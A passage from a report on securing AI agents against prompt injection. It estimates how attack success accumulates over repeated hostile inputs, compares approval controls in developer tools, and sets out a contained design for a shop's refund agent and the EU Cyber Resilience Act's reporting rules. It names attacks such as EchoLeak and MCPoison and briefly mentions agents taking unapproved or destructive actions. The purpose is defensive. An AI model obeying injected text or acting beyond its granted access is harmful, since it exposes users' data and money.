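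Meta also describes a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the traveler's personal details. It asks for confirmation before any booking, and it opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones the model composed. The second limit matters because a tool that only fetches pages can still send data out if the model puts stolen data into a web address, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

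An agent may switch properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to anything private, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta's rule would have helped in some of the known attacks but not in others. Cline's bug-sorting setup and Grok's wallet each had all three properties, and neither required a person to approve the step that did the damage. The thieves who used Drift's tokens and LiteLLM's leaked key never had to mislead a model, so the rule would not have stopped them. Those cases call for least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

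The rule also does not prevent smaller harms. An assistant with only two of the properties can still repeat a false price from a hostile review. A builder can add the third property by accident, because one ordinary connector may supply it. Meta suggests that tools could declare which properties they bring, so an application could refuse a dangerous combination or ask for approval.

### How repeated exposure adds up

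Even a model that resists almost every attack becomes a poor safeguard if attackers can keep trying. Suppose each hostile input succeeds with probability *p*, and the inputs are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that a single input fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* inputs fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

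1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 100 inputs independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

| Success rate per hostile input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row uses the success rate of OpenAI's automated attacker in indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra. That rate comes from OpenAI's own tests, so the row illustrates the formula and doesn't predict what would happen in a shop. To keep the chance of any success below 5% over 1,000 hostile inputs, *p* would have to be about one in 20,000.

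Only hostile inputs count toward *n*. If the shop receives 100 emails a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, the agent reads about 37 hostile ones a year. At *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one works is about 31%. An attacker targeting the shop could send that many in an afternoon.

The inputs are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible messages, of which one always works and 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. If the attacker picks one message at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of success is 1%. If the attacker sends each message once, success is certain. The formula gives 63% in both cases.

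Repeated attacks are therefore less dangerous than the formula suggests when the attacker sends the same text to the same model each time, and more dangerous when the attacker varies the text and learns from each failure. The earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer show the first effect: 200 attempts succeeded less often than 200 independent attempts would have.

Published scores also seldom give *p* for a single input. Peng and colleagues report 9.0% for their trained defense, but their measure allows the attacker ten attempts at each example. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed just under 1% of the time. Attackers triggered a malicious tool call by the same model in 4.7% of 949 test cases on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. Those cases used one standard style of attack, so an attacker who adapted to the model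 might do better.

The formula estimates how often an attack misleads the model, and the agent's design determines the consequences. If the shop's agent can only save drafts for a person to check, a successful attack might produce nothing worse than a strange draft, but the same attack could cost the shop money if the agent can pay refunds.

### How much freedom agents have now

Many agents depend on a person to approve risky actions. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), compares seven popular tools that connect a model to MCP connectors. The researchers rated each tool's risk from published flaws and from the protections it offers:

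| Tool | Control over actions | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | The user confirms most dangerous steps | Low to medium |
| Claude Code | The user sees commands before they run | Low to medium |
| Gemini CLI | The user confirms commands | Medium |
| Cursor | The user approves terminal commands by default | Medium to high |
| Continue | The user can switch on automatic approval | Medium to high |
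| Cline | The user can switch on automatic approval | High |
| Langflow | The builder can add filtering steps | Low to high |

The ratings are judgments, not measured rates, and the makers may have changed their products since the comparison in early 2026. The table covers tools that developers use at work, so it provides little evidence about the agents that startups offer to customers.

Cursor asks for approval and still has one of the higher ratings. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to click fatigue. An agent that edits many files produces a long list of requests, and a tired user may approve them all, including a malicious command. Attackers can also put a command in the part of a request that the screen cuts off. In an attack called MCPoison, a single approval of a connector's settings let the attacker run code on the user's machine repeatedly.

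Human approval reduces the risk only if the reviewer catches bad actions. If a reviewer stopped nine in ten of them, a 1% attack success rate would become 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 hostile inputs would fall from 63% to about 10%. If the reviewer approved requests without reading them, it would stay at 63%. A shop is more likely to get careful reviews if its agent asks for approval of three large refunds a day than if it asks for approval of every reply.

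Some agents also act too fast for anyone to follow, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC raised this concern in a summary of longer advice it had written with agencies in four other countries.

That longer document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends that several agents agree before a moderately risky action and that a person also approve a high-risk one. Agreement among agents may be a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the same hostile text could mislead several copies of the same model.

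The agencies also recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Read strictly, this advice would rule out the shop's refund agent, which handles money and customers' addresses, as well as many products that startups now sell. The advice is most persuasive as a starting point, and the agencies suggest beginning with little access and expanding it as an organization learns how the agent behaves.

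### Containing an agent by design

A company that wants an agent with all three properties can design it so that a misled model can do little. David C of the NCSC recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, instead of relying mainly on keeping hostile text away from the model. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH with one of the first major publications on this approach, in 2025. The agencies' guidance lists many of the same elements, such as separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

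For the bicycle shop's refund emails, a design along these lines could work as follows:

1. **The shop fixes the plan in advance.** Its code always reads the email, finds the order, decides on a refund and sends a reply, in that order. Nothing in an email can add a step, such as exporting the customer list.
2. **A reader model with no tools reads the email.** It fills in a short form with an order number and one reason from a fixed list. It cannot pass on free text, because a sentence copied from the email could carry the attacker's instructions to the next part.
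3. **Ordinary code checks the form.** It confirms that the order exists and belongs to a customer whose identity the shop has verified. It takes the refund amount from the order record, never from the email.
4. **A separate part acts, with narrow credentials.** Its key can refund only this order, only up to the price paid, and expires within minutes. It never sees the email.
5. **The system pauses and keeps a record.** Refunds wait a day before payment so that the owners can cancel them, and large ones need approval. The log is in a place where the agent cannot edit it.

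An attacker who completely controls the reader model can still choose the wrong reason or order number. The check in step 3 rejects someone else's order. The remaining risk is that a customer lies about a faulty chain to get a refund, which customers already did without AI.

Each of these parts addresses a weakness that the agencies or attackers have already identified. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews that access after launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays discovery. Narrow credentials would limit what the attacker could reach.

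In another scenario, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The request contains no hidden text or other trick. A tool that could only install updates could not have cleaned up the logs, whoever asked.

Credentials need a separate check, because holding one doesn't determine what its holder may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes this distinction and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. In the shop's case, the refund tool should act with the authority of the customer who wrote the email. If it acts with the owner's authority, a stranger can use the owner's powers by sending an email.

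David C describes a general form of this idea, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading email from a stranger would get only the tools the shop would give a stranger.

The drawback is that agents can do less. The Record reports that the author of one such proposal accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C doesn't say how many tasks would be lost, and the number would depend heavily on the product. The shop loses little with a fixed plan, because refund emails follow a routine. But a fixed plan would badly limit a research assistant, whose next step depends on the page it has just read, or an agent that has to carry out whatever a supplier's email requests. Meta also concedes that its rule suits some popular uses poorly,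 such as background jobs with nobody available to approve anything.

Before building anything, a startup can estimate how much it would lose by showing only a short form to the part of its agent that takes actions. It could take a hundred real customer requests and count how many that part could complete from the form alone. If the count is 95, the company could let the agent handle those and send the other five to a person. If it is only 30, the product depends on the model acting on what strangers write, and the owners should ask what the most harmful email could make it do.

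### Will better models and cheap audits be enough?

The problem could plausibly shrink without such restrictions. The newest models resist far more attacks than those of a year or two ago, and an automated audit of a small application may cost tens of dollars in computing. Better training also seems to help. Against an attacking model trained to beat each defense, Peng and colleagues' method did much better than a rival method that scored whole answers, for which they measured a 61.2% success rate. If both trends continue, a startup could get most of its protection by using a current model and running an audit before each release.

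The NCSC believes better models will not remove the need for containment. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection. He advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The agency repeated the point after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice from August 20, 2026, which the NCSC plans to replace with formal guidance. The NCSC tells organizations not to rely only on safeguards in a model or an agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommends isolated environments that block network connections by default, a separate identity for each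 agent and short-lived credentials. It also wants organizations to be able to stop an agent immediately. These measures would limit the damage whether an attacker misled the agent or it went wrong on its own.

SQL injection's history gives some support to both sides. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, so an old and widespread flaw can fade once tools have safe defaults. But that took about a decade of breaches, and programmers had a complete fix to adopt. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, with no equivalent fix to end it.

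The two positions partly concern different flaws. Cheap audits look for mistakes in code, such as an order page that doesn't check whose order it is displaying, and most of the known exposures came from mistakes like that. The optimists could well be right about these flaws, provided someone also fixes them. An audit can also flag an agent with too much access, but it cannot certify that a model will refuse instructions in the next hostile email, so the NCSC has the stronger argument on injection.

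How much access a company should give an agent depends on the worst action the agent could take with it. If each hostile input has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 10%. A shop could accept that risk for an assistant that sometimes quotes a wrong price, but few owners would accept it for an agent that can empty a bank account. Better models can make products like the pricing assistant quite safe in practice, but an agent that can move money needs limits in code until attacks succeed far less often than in any test so far against attackers who adapt.

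Researchers have studied attacks on agents more than ways to contain them. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and finds 3.9 papers on attacks for each one on defense. About 66% of the papers concern the text that reaches a model, while four (4.7%) concern what an agent does with its tools. The review is small, and its search may have missed some work published since late 2024. Of the quality criteria it used to score the papers, relevance to real systems had the lowest average, 2.9 out of 5. Startups therefore have less research to draw on for tested ways to limit an agent than for examples of attacks.

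### What European law requires of small vendors

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products sold in its member states. Its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) confirms. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on those rules, a manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines are short:

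| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

The company files once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the company has its main base and, except in unusual circumstances, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time.

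Many of the products covered so far fall outside these rules. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, explains that the rules cover a product only if users receive something they can run, for example by download. Software that runs only on the seller's servers is generally exempt. A remote service counts as part of an installed product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the service or is responsible for it.

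Applied to the kinds of product described earlier, those tests probably give these results:

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bicycle shop's website assistant | No | It runs on the shop's server |
| A booking site generated by Lovable | No | Customers use it over the web |
| A paid AI companion app for phones | Yes, with the maker's own server | Users install it, and it needs the server to work |
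| A paid chatbot plugin that a shop installs on its site | Yes | The shop receives and runs the software |
| A remote connector | No | It runs on its author's server |
| A hobbyist's free, open-source connector | No | Its author does not supply it commercially |

These are readings of the guidance, which is not legally binding, and courts may decide differently. A free product is not always exempt, because it can still count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services or requires personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility.

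In practice, the exemption for hosted software covers many applications. Nearly all the AI-written projects that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications, and most scans for open databases also looked at websites. Other laws may still apply to hosted services. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points to NIS2, an EU security law that covers some digital service providers, and DORA, which covers technology used in finance. Data protection law applies to personal data wherever the software runs, and it also requires certain leaks to be reported.

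The reporting duty also depends on evidence that small companies often lack. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. An open message store found by a well-meaning researcher would probably not meet that definition, even if it held 300 million messages. A company without logs may never learn of a theft that would meet it.

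The Commission's page describes seemingly confidential channels between companies and authorities and doesn't mention publishing these filings, although Brombach calls them public reports. If the authorities published totals, these could be the first official count of confirmed attacks on small vendors' installed products.

Most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027, and could have a larger effect than the reporting rules. A manufacturer will have to assess its product's security risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, the manufacturer can't base that level on its own tolerance for risk or its preferred budget. The chatbot supplier in the earlier example could therefore no longer accept a security risk because skipping an $8,000 review was profitable, if customers install its product.

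The manufacturer must also test the product regularly and handle its flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. That is a long commitment for projects like those Deng and colleagues collected, which typically received little more than a week of work.
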